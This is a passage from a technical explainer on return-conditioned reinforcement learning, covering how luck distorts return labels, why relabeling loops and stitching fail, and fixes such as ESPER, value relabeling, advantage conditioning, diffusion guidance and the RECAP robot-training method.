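I is the action-influence under the faithful label, and Ĩ is the same quantity under the proxy. The last term is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the two labels. In the kitchen, the ratio is about 4.6 for the threshold of 5 and about −10.7 for the request for 8. The request for 8 has the greater influence on the policy, but the two labels rank the patio and the hall in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1.

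Russo finds the same pattern in a larger example with 100 levers. Ninety-nine of them have an average reward of 0.5, but their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. The last lever reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds favor the reliable lever and improve the policy much more than the faithful label does. If the threshold rises too far, the policy begins to favor the volatile levers and eventually does worse than pulling levers at random.

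Setting the threshold well therefore requires knowing roughly how much of the spread in returns is due to luck. A log of only each run's total return doesn't show this directly, because a single lucky run looks the same as a single skillful one. Telling them apart requires repeated outcomes of similar behavior.

### Giving every run a label without luck

One remedy is to label a run with something the agent controls. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives a test for such labels. A label z that occurs in the data is one the policy can achieve every time if and only if

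$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

Knowing the label mustn't change the odds of what happens after the agent's actions. In the cup house, the living room is crowded half the time but never in the runs that returned 8, so the label 8 fails this test. The label "went through the living room" passes because knowing it doesn't change the odds that the room was crowded.

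The paper's method, ESPER, learns labels that pass this test in three stages:

1. A network assigns each run to a cluster. A second network tries to predict the recorded actions from the state and the cluster, and a third tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters to help the action predictor and hurt the state predictor.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
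3. A policy trains in the same way as Decision Transformer, with this average in place of the return each run actually got.

A cluster of only lucky runs would help the third network predict the next state, so the training discourages such clusters. Putting every run in one cluster would also remove the information about luck, but then the second network couldn't distinguish different kinds of behavior. In the cup house, the ideal clusters would correspond to the three routes, with the label 5 for the patio runs, 3 for the living-room runs and 4 for the corridor runs. No run would have the label 8, and requesting 5 would send the robot across the patio.

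The researchers tested ESPER on the gambling example and two games, with three training runs per method. The best possible average is 1 in each case:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In a Connect Four experiment, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column when it should. The first player can always force a win with perfect play, or it can stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope the opponent doesn't block them. Half the data comes from a nearly perfect player and half from a player that only stacks. Both ways of winning have a return of 1, but ESPER's clusters separated them.

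The size of ESPER's advantage in this game is unclear. Decision Transformer averaged 0.80 in the paper's main results, but the text gives 0.2 as the limit for return conditioning. A simpler network without history averaged 0.24. ESPER scored higher than all three figures.

The third task is a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The player succeeds by building a tile worth 128. Decision Transformer succeeded less than 60% of the time, and increasing its training data from 250,000 to 5 million steps made no difference. ESPER came closer to the requested success rate as its data grew. Its learned labels also matched the skill levels of the two players that produced the data, which suggests it had separated their runs.

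If nothing is random, ESPER's ideal solution puts each run in its own cluster, which makes the method ordinary return conditioning. On the nine locomotion datasets, where there was little luck to remove, ESPER averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer 62.7, so removing luck did not lower the average score. But ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary because one network trains against another.

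Yang and colleagues found that ESPER removes luck in the next state but not in the reward. It also gives two clusters the same label if their average returns are equal, so the policy may blend two very different behaviors. They also found an error in the original version of ESPER's theorem. If a cluster contains the runs "left, left" and "right, right", a policy without memory learns to go each way half the time at both steps, so it sometimes goes "left, right", which never occurs in the cluster. The corrected theorem requires a policy that remembers the history of the run.

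Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, doesn't condition on a number. It learns a summary z of how the run continues, under the constraint that z contains no information about chance events:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0.$$

Here h_t is the history before step t, and MI is *mutual information*, a measure of how much information one quantity provides about another. Given the history, state and action, z must provide no further information about the reward or the next state, though it can still provide information about which actions come later. To act, the method samples many possible summaries for the starting state, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues proved that the policy then earns the estimated average, assuming perfect training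 and data that matches the real environment.

On the two-action problem where return conditioning couldn't choose, the new method came close to the best possible result at every level of reliability. In a small grid world where an agent slips on ice, it performed about the same as Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good policy. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer was barely better than plain cloning, while the new method still performed reasonably well. It also generally did better on simulated robots with noise added to their movements, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

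Both remedies require an estimate of average return, which return conditioning had avoided. This estimate is simpler than Q-learning's because it averages the returns of whole runs without bootstrapping. But value-based methods already average over luck, and CQL solved the gambling example without clustering. Return conditioning therefore loses some of its advantage in simplicity when the environment is very random.

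### Does repeating the process help?

Upside-down reinforcement learning was designed as a loop, so later rounds might correct the errors of earlier ones. They can when there is a single fixed objective, which is the case that the 2021 proof by Štrupl and colleagues covers. With several goals or requested returns, each round pools the runs the agent made for all of them, which can prevent the loop from ever reaching the best policy.

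*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with probability p and the other goal with probability 1 − p. The agent receives each goal equally often and takes one action. The best policy picks the action that matches the goal, so it succeeds with probability p.

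Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent starts with the best policy. After pooling, half the data comes from each action. Of the runs that reached the first goal, 60% took the matching action and 40% got there by accident. The relabeled policy therefore picks the matching action only 60% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The next round produces the same policy again, as does every later one:

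| Chance that an action reaches its own goal | Best possible success rate | Success rate after one or more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent reaches the same success rate if it starts by choosing at random. "Diverge" in the paper's title therefore means settling on a policy that isn't the best one.

The earlier example from Eysenbach and colleagues showed how pooling can undo what an agent has learned. In this example, randomness makes the pooling harmful. If actions always worked, every run that reached the first goal would have taken the matching action, so relabeling would separate the pooled data perfectly. Štrupl and colleagues proved more generally that the loop can't converge to the best policy for two goals if they require different actions on the last step and every action has some chance of reaching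 either goal.

The method still often works in practice. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, explain this by how little randomness many test environments contain. They proved that in a nearly deterministic environment, the policy is still close to optimal after any fixed number of rounds. In a fully deterministic one, a single round is enough, as in the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues. In the table above, the gap likewise shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 1 as p rises from 0.6 to 0.99.

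The results for a loop that runs forever are weaker. Štrupl and colleagues proved near-optimality in two special cases, one of which is when each command has only one optimal policy. For a version that mixes a little random behavior into the policy after each round, they proved it without those restrictions. This version resembles Online Decision Transformer, which continues to gather data and deliberately keeps its actions varied.

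In certain environments that involve chance, the loop can be unstable. A tiny change in the probabilities can cause a large jump in how often the resulting policy reaches its goals. These results all assume unlimited data, a finite number of states, and no neural network errors. They also don't cover keeping only the best runs, as the original experiments did.

Standard benchmarks have probably made return conditioning look more reliable than it is. *You Can't Count on Luck* points out that Atari games and simulated walking robots are deterministic or nearly so, unlike driving, holding a conversation or navigating an unknown place.

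### Where does luck enter when the output is text?

When a model only writes text and a fixed program grades it, the same answer to the same question always gets the same score, so none of the score is due to luck. Luck enters when the model interacts with something else.

Other people are one source of luck. A high score after a conversation may mean that the model explained something well, or that the user already understood it. *You Can't Count on Luck* suggests that other agents will probably be the largest source of randomness in real use. In competitive games, a high return may reflect a weak opponent, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes. An earlier method instead labels actions with the return they would earn against the worst possible opponent, but that label is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

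Luck can also come from tools. Suppose a software agent can test a change to a database before applying it, and it scores higher if it finishes quickly. Skipping the test saves time and usually does no harm, but occasionally destroys the data. The fastest successful runs all skipped the test, so an agent conditioned on the highest score would learn to skip it too. If the agent can't see which changes are dangerous, its successes without testing depend on luck from its point of view, even when the outcome isn't random.

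Graders can also introduce luck. Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 5, and a careful answer always gets a 4. A joking answer gets a 5 from a third of raters and a 1 from the rest. If each answer has only one rating, all the answers rated 5 are jokes. A model asked for a 5 would joke every time and get an average rating of about 2.3. Averaging many ratings of each answer before training would largely prevent this, because the careful answers would then have the highest labels.

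## Can these models do better than the best behavior in their data?

Even if each action always has the same result, a request for a high return can fail because the log may contain no run that good. Whether a model can then do better than its data depends on what "better" means.

These models can clearly beat the average run in their data, as the cup robot did and as Decision Transformer did in the Key-to-Door task. Filtered imitation can do this too. It is much harder to stitch parts of different runs into one that is better than any of them. Value-based methods are built to do this, but return conditioning does it only in favorable cases. There is little evidence that models can reliably respond correctly when asked for a return higher than any in the data.

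### Asking for more than anyone has earned

The simplest test is to vary the requested return and measure the return the model achieves. Within the range of the data, Decision Transformer's returns closely followed the requests, as one would expect from imitation. Chen and colleagues report that requests above the dataset's maximum worked on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, and conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

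It is hard to tell how far the model exceeded the best example in its Seaquest data, because the requested and achieved scores are probably on different scales. In their main experiments, they requested 1,450 and describe this as about five times the dataset's maximum, which puts the maximum near 290. But plain cloning averaged 969 points on the same data, and a clone shouldn't score three times as high as the best run it copies. On Qbert, the other game with a request of about five times the maximum, the model did no better than plain cloning.

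The training objective doesn't determine how a model responds to such a request, so the response depends on how the network happens to generalize. The loss adds up prediction errors on recorded combinations of state, label and action. In the original cup log, the labels in the kitchen are 4, 5 and 8, which go with the hall, the patio and the hall. One network might treat 9 like 8 and enter the hall. Another might fall back on the most common action and cross the patio. If both predict the recorded actions equally well, they have the same loss, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't favor either.

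The Atari version of Decision Transformer passes each return through a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Very large requested returns may therefore all produce nearly the same input, in which case the model would barely distinguish a request for five times the maximum from any other very high request.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, provide a broader test. They trained a simple return-conditioned network on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets and tried three fixed requests, on the scale where an expert gets 100. Averaging their scores by type of data gives:

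| Training data | Request 70 | Request 90 | Request 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets without an expert's runs | 45.9 | 44.5 | 33.1 |
| Three datasets with an expert's runs | 71.8 | 85.5 | 101.3 |

When the data included an expert's behavior, models scored higher when asked for a higher score. On each of the other six datasets, requesting 110 gave a lower score than requesting 70. For example, the score of the half-cheetah trained on a mediocre policy's data fell from 43 to 25. An excessive request can therefore make the behavior worse instead of producing the best behavior the model has learned.

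### A good return can be too rare to learn from

Requests within the recorded range can also fail. Even in a world without chance, a network trained on a finite log may be far from the ideal conditioned policy if the requested return is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the difference:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}.$$

Here π_f is the ideal conditioned policy, π̂_f is the trained one, and H is the number of steps. L measures how far the trained network is from the true action frequencies. C limits how much more often the ideal policy visits a state than the behavior policy does. α is again the return coverage, but it now has to hold in every state. If the network can fit the data, the guarantee improves with the fourth root of the dataset's size. Keeping the same guarantee when the coverage halves therefore takes 16 times as much data.

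They also give an example in which the coverage is extremely small even though only the recorded choices are random. An agent enters either a red room or a blue room. In the red room, the right action earns 1 point and lets the agent continue. In the blue room, the right action earns half a point. After one wrong action in either room, the agent can earn no more points. In the recorded data, the agent enters each room half the time, then picks the right action 10% of the time in the red room and 50% in the blue room.

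An agent that never makes a mistake earns twice as much in the red room, so it should go there. But consider the runs that earned 5 points:

- In the red room, this takes five right actions in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.
- In the blue room, it takes ten in a row, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

More than 50 times as many of these runs come from the blue room, so a request for 5 almost always sends the agent there. A request for 6 or 7 makes the preference for the blue room even stronger. Only a request for more than H/2 points rules it out, since half a point per step can't add up to that much. The chance that a recorded run earns this much is at most

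$$10^{-H/2}.$$

With 20 steps, that is one run in ten billion, and every two extra steps make it ten times rarer. Filtering has the same problem, because the best 10% or even 0.1% of the runs come mostly from the blue room.

Q-learning needs far less data. About 5% of runs enter the red room and take the right action there, and each of these runs shows that the action earns 1 point and leaves the agent free to repeat it. A log of 100 runs will almost certainly contain one. Q-learning can then calculate the value of repeating the action 19 times, even if no run did so.

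Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a similar failure case for neural networks. In their simulation, an agent wanders at random, earning 1 point for every step in a goal area and losing 1 point for every step in a wide ring around it. Nearly every walk that reaches the goal therefore loses points overall. Return-conditioned models trained on these walks never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, they did well, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method.

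Decision Transformer, however, did better than both value-based methods on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen with a robotic hand. The data contained good returns but covered few states. On a related dataset with 5,000 expert runs, the value-based methods' performance recovered.

### Two runs that would be better as one

Stitching fails for a similar reason, and two runs are enough to show it. The example below adapts one from Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, to the cup house. The log contains only these runs, and one of them reaches the hall by a slow detour through the pantry:

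| Run | In the kitchen | In the hall | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry run | Label 5: go through the pantry (−4) | Label 9: cross the living room (−1 + 10) | 5 |
| Corridor run | Label 4: enter the hall directly (−1) | Label 5: take the corridor (−5 + 10) | 4 |

The best route combines the start of the corridor run with the end of the pantry run, for a return of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Q-learning finds it easily because it learns from the pantry run that the hall is worth 9. Entering the hall directly is therefore worth −1 + 9 = 8, while going through the pantry is worth −4 + 9 = 5.

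A return-conditioned robot asked for 5 goes through the pantry and earns 5. Asked for 4, it enters the hall directly, but its request then rises to 5, which leads it down the corridor. No label in the kitchen matches a request for 8. The robot would succeed if it happened to enter the hall directly, because its request would then rise to 9, which would lead it to the living room. But nothing in the log links a request for 8 to that move, and the closest label, 5, goes with the pantry.

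Conditioning on history can make this harder. In the data, a robot that reaches the hall directly always takes the corridor next, so that history never appears with a label of 9, even though the hall does.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues observed this effect in a simulated area where an agent had to reach a goal from the bottom. Some recorded runs started at the bottom and went up, missing the goal, while others started at the left and reached it. A simple return-conditioned network that did not take past steps as input did almost as well as the value-based methods, but Decision Transformer failed completely. The simple network had not learned what a high requested return meant at the bottom. It went up, as the recorded runs from there did, until it reached places where runs with high returns had gone to the goal. When the researchers added runs that started at the bottom and went right, the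 simple network failed too.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proved that a better network can't solve this in general. The paper constructs two environments with different rewards whose logs become identical when split into separate examples of a state, a return-to-go and an action. Any method that trains on those examples without a history must produce the same policy for both environments, so it fails in at least one. This holds even if the log includes every action in every state. The paper also proves a weaker result for Decision Transformer with a history of any length, assuming it responds to unfamiliar requests by mixing the behaviors in its data.

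Yamagata and colleagues tested the limit more directly by removing the best runs from the hopper's replay data. CQL then generally scored higher than the best remaining run, but Decision Transformer never did. Decision Transformer did combine different walks in the shortest-path demonstration, but the special rule for choosing its target was important there.

### More data does not supply the missing combination

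*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a very large log may not contain every useful combination of behaviors. Suppose some operators drive only between the kitchen and the hall, and others only between the hall and the balcony. The log then contains many runs that start in the kitchen and many that end on the balcony, but none that do both, no matter how many runs these operators add.

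A model trained to reach goals by imitation would therefore be asked to go from a familiar starting place to a familiar goal that its training data never paired with it. Ghugare and colleagues call the ability to handle such pairs *combinatorial generalization*. Supervised learning theory guarantees good performance only on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. These pairs come from a different distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

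They found that the standard D4RL mazes are a poor test of stitching, because most of the pairs used for testing also occur in the training data. In their own mazes, each data-collecting policy stayed within one region, and the test goals lay in other regions. Both Decision Transformer and a simpler network performed poorly. Neither ten times as much data nor extra layers helped Decision Transformer much. The small successes that remained seemed to come from accidental regularities in the data.

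Their fix creates the missing pairs before training. The program groups similar states and takes a recorded example of acting in state s on the way to goal g. It then finds another run that passes near g and replaces g with a place that the second run reached later. In the example above, a run from the kitchen to the hall would become an example of how to set out for the balcony.

This raised the simpler network's success rate on five of six mazes. It also helped on tasks with images, including one that conditioned on return, where an agent earned 1 point for each of two keys. The agent collected only one key in every recorded run, and the researchers requested a return of 2. The method doesn't need a value function, but it relies on the same assumption, that the agent can continue from a shared state no matter how it got there. It also needs a way to measure whether two states are close,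 which could fail when a wall separates two nearby points.

### Writing learned values into the labels

There are two reasons to repair return conditioning instead of using Q-learning, which already stitches. First, value-based methods did poorly with late rewards. Second, Q-learning requires *Bellman completeness*, which means the Q-network must be able to represent the result of every update as well as the final values. A larger network doesn't necessarily meet this condition. Zhou and colleagues constructed environments where a small policy network of fixed size can represent the best behavior, while a comparable Q-network must grow in proportion to the number of states. This advantage assumes that the data includes optimal runs.

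The repair by Yamagata and colleagues tries to get the benefits of both. It first trains CQL on the log to obtain an estimated value V̂ for each state. It then works backward through every run and computes new labels:

$$R_{t-1} \leftarrow r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t, \hat V(s_t)\big).$$

If the estimated value of the next state is higher than the return the run got from there, the estimate replaces that return. In the corridor run, the hall has a recorded label of 5 but a value of 9, so the label in the kitchen changes from 4 to −1 + 9 = 8. The log now contains an example that pairs "8 in the kitchen" with entering the hall directly. Decision Transformer can train on the new labels without any other change, and when asked for 8, it goes through the hall and the living room.

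| Task | CQL | Decision Transformer | With learned values in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, best random runs removed | 40.0 | 15.9 | 42.2 |
| U-shaped maze | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Medium maze | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| Large maze | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 |
| Walker's replay data, reward only at the end | 3.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The repair improved Decision Transformer on all four tasks that required finding a route. The repaired model still scored below CQL in the mazes, partly because CQL discounts later rewards, so its values were often lower than the undiscounted labels and the rule did not use them. Discounting the labels too raised the scores in the three mazes to 82.9, 48.5 and 62.0, though the large maze needed a different discount from the others.

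In the last row, the new labels lowered the score by more than 40%. The relabeling rule relies on CQL underestimating values, but on the walker's data CQL overestimated them in most states, so the new labels were higher than the returns the recorded actions could achieve. Making CQL more conservative raised the score from 29.6 to 46.9, still below the score with the original labels. Relabeling brings back bootstrapping and the overestimated values that return conditioning was supposed to avoid. On the locomotion tasks with ordinary rewards, it produced no overall gain to offset these problems.

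### Choosing a new request at every step

Other fixes keep the recorded labels and change the target the model is given. A single starting target doesn't work well for a model that plays many games, since 20 points is an excellent score in Pong and a poor one in Seaquest.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) has the model predict the returns that are likely from the current point in the game, then chooses a target from a distribution that favors the higher ones:

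$$P(R) \propto P_\theta(R \mid \text{history})\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

P_θ is the model's prediction, R_low and R_high are the limits on the return, and κ sets how strongly to prefer high returns. In the kitchen of the original cup house, the recorded returns of 4, 5 and 8 have probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. With κ = 0 the target follows those frequencies, and with κ = 4 the target is 8 about 86% of the time. A return of 9 is never the target if the model gives it zero probability. Kumar and colleagues derived the same exponential weighting for returns, but here it applies only to the choice of request.

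The model chooses a new target return at every step, as it did in the shortest-path demonstration by Chen and colleagues. Once the robot reaches the hall by any route, its next target can be the best return available from there, regardless of the target chosen in the kitchen.

Liu and colleagues condition their policy in each state on the highest return-to-go that the log contains from that state at that step. They proved that in a deterministic environment, this never does worse than conditioning on any recorded return at the start and subtracting each reward as it is received. It does better whenever the best recorded run from the starting state passes through a state from which another run went on to earn more.

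When there are many possible states, the robot will rarely be in exactly the same state as one in the data, so a second network has to estimate the best return. Liu and colleagues train it to predict a high quantile, such as the level that 99% of the returns from similar states don't exceed. The right quantile depends on how common good runs are. In a simple maze where 10% of the runs reached the goal, stitching succeeded with the 95% level but not the 85% level. When only 1% reached it, the 90% level failed and they needed the 99% level. The method removes the need to guess a target return, but choosing the quantile still requires knowing roughly how rare success is.

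With the 99% level, their simple network averaged 50.6 on the six locomotion datasets without expert data and 99.4 on the three with it. No single fixed request did well on both groups. Much of this improvement comes from avoiding requests that are too high or too low, which doesn't require stitching.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) addresses the problem with histories. At each step, its model estimates the highest return the agent could get given histories of different lengths, and uses the length with the highest estimate. If the cup robot has entered the hall directly, the model estimates a return of 5 from the full history, because the run that began this way took the corridor. It estimates 9 from the hall alone, so it drops the history and the robot crosses the living room. If the robot is already on a good run, the model keeps the history.

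All three methods estimate the returns available from the current situation, which is a kind of value function. They can join a better ending to the current run. But because they avoid bootstrapping by fitting the estimate to recorded returns, they can't identify when a poor run began with the right first move. In the example with two runs, the highest return recorded from the kitchen is 5, so the robot starts through the pantry and never gets the chance to enter the hall directly.

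To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose relabeling the runs backward, using the best return recorded at the next state:

$$g_h \leftarrow r_h + \max\big(f^*(s_{h+1}),\, g_{h+1}\big).$$

Here f* is the highest label in that state before the current pass. One pass changes the corridor run's label in the kitchen from 4 to 8, and the robot then takes the best route. More passes carry the rewards of good endings back to earlier states. They proved that in a task with H steps and no randomness, H − 1 passes recover the best policy possible using the recorded actions. By then, however, the procedure closely resembles Q-learning, since it repeatedly adds the reward to the best result known from the next state.

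The experiments suggest that learned values still improve performance beyond what better return requests achieve. In one of the harder mazes for a four-legged robot, Decision Transformer scored 0 out of 100, and requesting the best return supported by the data raised the score only to about 3. When Liu and colleagues also used a learned Q-function to train the policy, the score rose to about 50.

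Chance also remains a problem, because the highest return recorded from a state is often the result of luck. Liu and colleagues describe failure in random environments as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

### Simulating the missing runs

Zhou and colleagues instead create complete new runs for the model to imitate. Their method trains one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behavior policy. The second network then acts in the environment simulated by the first, and the method keeps only the runs whose predicted return is higher than any return in the original data. Finally, it trains a return-conditioned policy on those runs.

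In the two-run example, the imitated policy would enter the hall directly half the time and then cross the living room half the time, so about a quarter of the simulated runs would follow the best route. The method finds this route without a value function or bootstrapping.

The researchers tested this in a maze where half the runs reached the goal by a long detour and half started along the short route but stopped partway. The best return in the data was 71.8. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and cloning the best 10% averaged 54.0, while the new method averaged 91.5. CQL averaged only 34.8, with large differences between training runs, so a value-based method that can stitch in principle may not do so in practice.

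In three other tasks, a robot arm had to complete two stages, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside, but each recorded run showed only one stage. Decision Transformer never succeeded, CQL succeeded 11% to 34% of the time, and the new method succeeded 48% to 68% of the time. The result for a drawer blocked by another drawer is the hardest to interpret, because imitating the behavior policy already succeeded 61% of the time, so the improvement was small.

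The method replaces the errors of a value function with those of a simulator. Because it keeps only runs with record predicted returns, it tends to select runs whose returns the simulator overestimates. It also relies on the imitated policy to produce a good combination by chance. For the red and blue rooms, it would have to simulate about ten billion runs of 20 steps to find one that earns more than 10 points, whereas Q-learning could find the right room from the original 100 runs.

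## How do newer methods make a policy respond to a request for better actions?

The pantry run and the corridor run can also be joined without a simulator, by giving each move its own label. The label is the advantage, which compares a move with what usually happens from the same place. One way to estimate it is to add up the rewards over the next N steps, add the value of the state reached by then, and subtract the value of the state where the move began:

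$$\hat A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

In the log with those two runs, the average return-to-go is 4.5 in the kitchen and 7 in the hall. With N = 1, entering the hall directly has an advantage of −1 + 7 − 4.5 = +1.5, and going through the pantry has an advantage of −4 + 7 − 4.5 = −1.5. From the hall, entering the living room has an advantage of +2, and entering the corridor has −2. A robot asked for positive advantages therefore enters the hall directly, crosses the living room and earns 8, which neither run did. Advantages label the corridor run's first move as good and its second as bad, whereas a whole-run return labels both as poor.

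### How much luck does a value function remove?

In the cup house with the party, the kitchen has a value of 4.4 and the hall 4.5. Entering the hall gets the advantage label −1 + 4.5 − 4.4 = −0.9 in all 40 runs where the robot went there, including the ten lucky ones that returned 8. Crossing the patio gets +0.6. A request for a positive advantage now sends the robot across the patio, which is the best choice.

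The reward-conditioned policies of 2019 also used the advantage, but calculated it with the actual rewards from the rest of the run instead of the estimate V(s_{t+N}). In the kitchen example, this gives a lucky run a label of 8 − 4.4 = +3.6, which still includes all the later luck.

The newer estimate still includes luck within the N steps. In the hall, crossing an empty living room gets +4.5 and crossing a crowded one gets −5.5, although the operators made the same choice. Removing this luck too requires an estimate Q(s, a) for each action, which averages over both outcomes.

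Even when each move is labeled separately, its label also depends on what the old policy did next. In the example with the red and blue rooms, most recorded runs in the red room failed quickly, so entering it has a negative advantage even though it is the better room for an agent that makes no mistakes.

### Guidance as policy improvement

A positive label moves the policy in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, showed how to adjust the size of the change after training. They start from policies of the form

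$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, f(A(s,a)),$$

where π₀ is the behavior policy and f is any function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. Success conditioning and the exponential weights of KL-regularized learning both have this form. If the new policy makes one choice and the old policy makes the rest, the average return is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Q\,f(A)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f(A)]} \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Q] = V.$$

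The inequality holds because Q and f(A) rise together, so actions with a high Q get larger weights. As with success conditioning, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one when it makes all the choices.

Raising f to a power w ≥ 0 doesn't change the order in which it ranks the actions, so the result still holds. By the Bayes formula, f is proportional to the conditioned policy divided by the unconditioned one. This gives

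$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, o)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right)^{w},$$

where o is the label "good". A weight of 0 is behavior cloning, and a weight of 1 is ordinary conditioning. Larger weights amplify the difference between the two, which is called *guidance*. In the tea example, the operators crossed the patio 60% of the time, and conditioning on success raised this to 75%. A weight of 2 raises it to 86%, and a weight of 5 to 98%.

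With two routes, one can calculate these probabilities directly. A robot arm has a continuous range of possible movements, so its policy often uses *diffusion* or *flow matching* instead. These methods start from random numbers and turn them into an action through a series of small corrections. The corrections depend on the gradient of the log-probability, and taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum:

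$$\nabla_a \log \pi_w = \nabla_a \log \pi_0(a \mid s) + w\big(\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s, o) - \nabla_a \log \pi_0(a \mid s)\big).$$

At each correction, the program runs the network with and without the label and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. The same network can run both ways because training hides the label in 10% of examples. The user can then try several amplification strengths on one trained model, whereas a method that weights its training examples needs a new training run for each strength.

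In the first set of experiments, the label was 1 if the estimated advantage was at least zero and 0 otherwise. Frans and colleagues found that higher guidance weights could help, even though in theory the weight should make no difference with these labels, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. This is probably because the trained network only partly separates good actions from bad ones, and guidance widens the gap.

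All methods in this comparison used the same value function. On nine simulated tasks, such as steering a robot through a maze or moving blocks, the guided policy averaged 37 out of 100. A diffusion policy trained with exponential weights averaged 28, and one trained to maximize the estimated value averaged 27. The guided policy also matched or beat both of these policies on eight other robot-arm tasks. But results varied widely between training runs, and in one maze the guided policy averaged 75 with a standard deviation of 43.

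When the label is a goal, guidance doesn't need a value function, because hindsight relabeling teaches the network which actions tend to lead to which goals. On 24 goal-reaching tasks, a fixed guidance weight of 3 raised the average success rate from 17% to 22%, helping on 17 tasks and hurting on three. The gain was larger for a two-level system, in which one policy picks intermediate goals and another reaches them. Guiding both levels raised the average from 28% to 41% on 17 tasks.

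Frans and colleagues proved only that a guided policy is at least as good as the unconditioned one, so a guidance weight of 3 could still do worse than a weight of 1. Their proof also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and all their tests were in simulation.

### RECAP: practice, grade, retrain

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied advantage conditioning to real robots in *π\*0.6*, named after Physical Intelligence's model. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Their training method, RECAP, first prepares the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of one task and repeats these steps:

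1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each run as a success or failure, and in some runs an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network trains on all the data collected for the task. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large penalty, so in successful runs the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left.
3. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action over the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
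4. The policy trains to imitate all the recorded actions given these labels, with the label hidden 30% of the time.
5. The new policy acts with the label "Advantage: positive", and the cycle repeats.

The value network divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent that a run will probably finish soon but might fail. The value is the average of this distribution. The network is trained to predict the bin each run actually fell into, so there is no bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that estimating Q from other policies' data could produce better policies, but they found their simpler estimate very reliable.

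The one exception to the labeling rule is that human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that an expert's correction is good. Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in each round, because continuing from the previous round could let them drift.

The threshold determines how selective the label is. For most tasks, about 40% of the robot's own actions during practice counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, only about 10% did. A stricter threshold has a similar effect to a higher guidance weight, but it is applied during training.

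The baseline below is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. Throughput means successful runs per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% after two rounds; success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; about half as many failures; success below 90% |
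| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; about half as many failures; success above 90% |
| Assembling, labeling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds; about 90% success at folding and at labeling |

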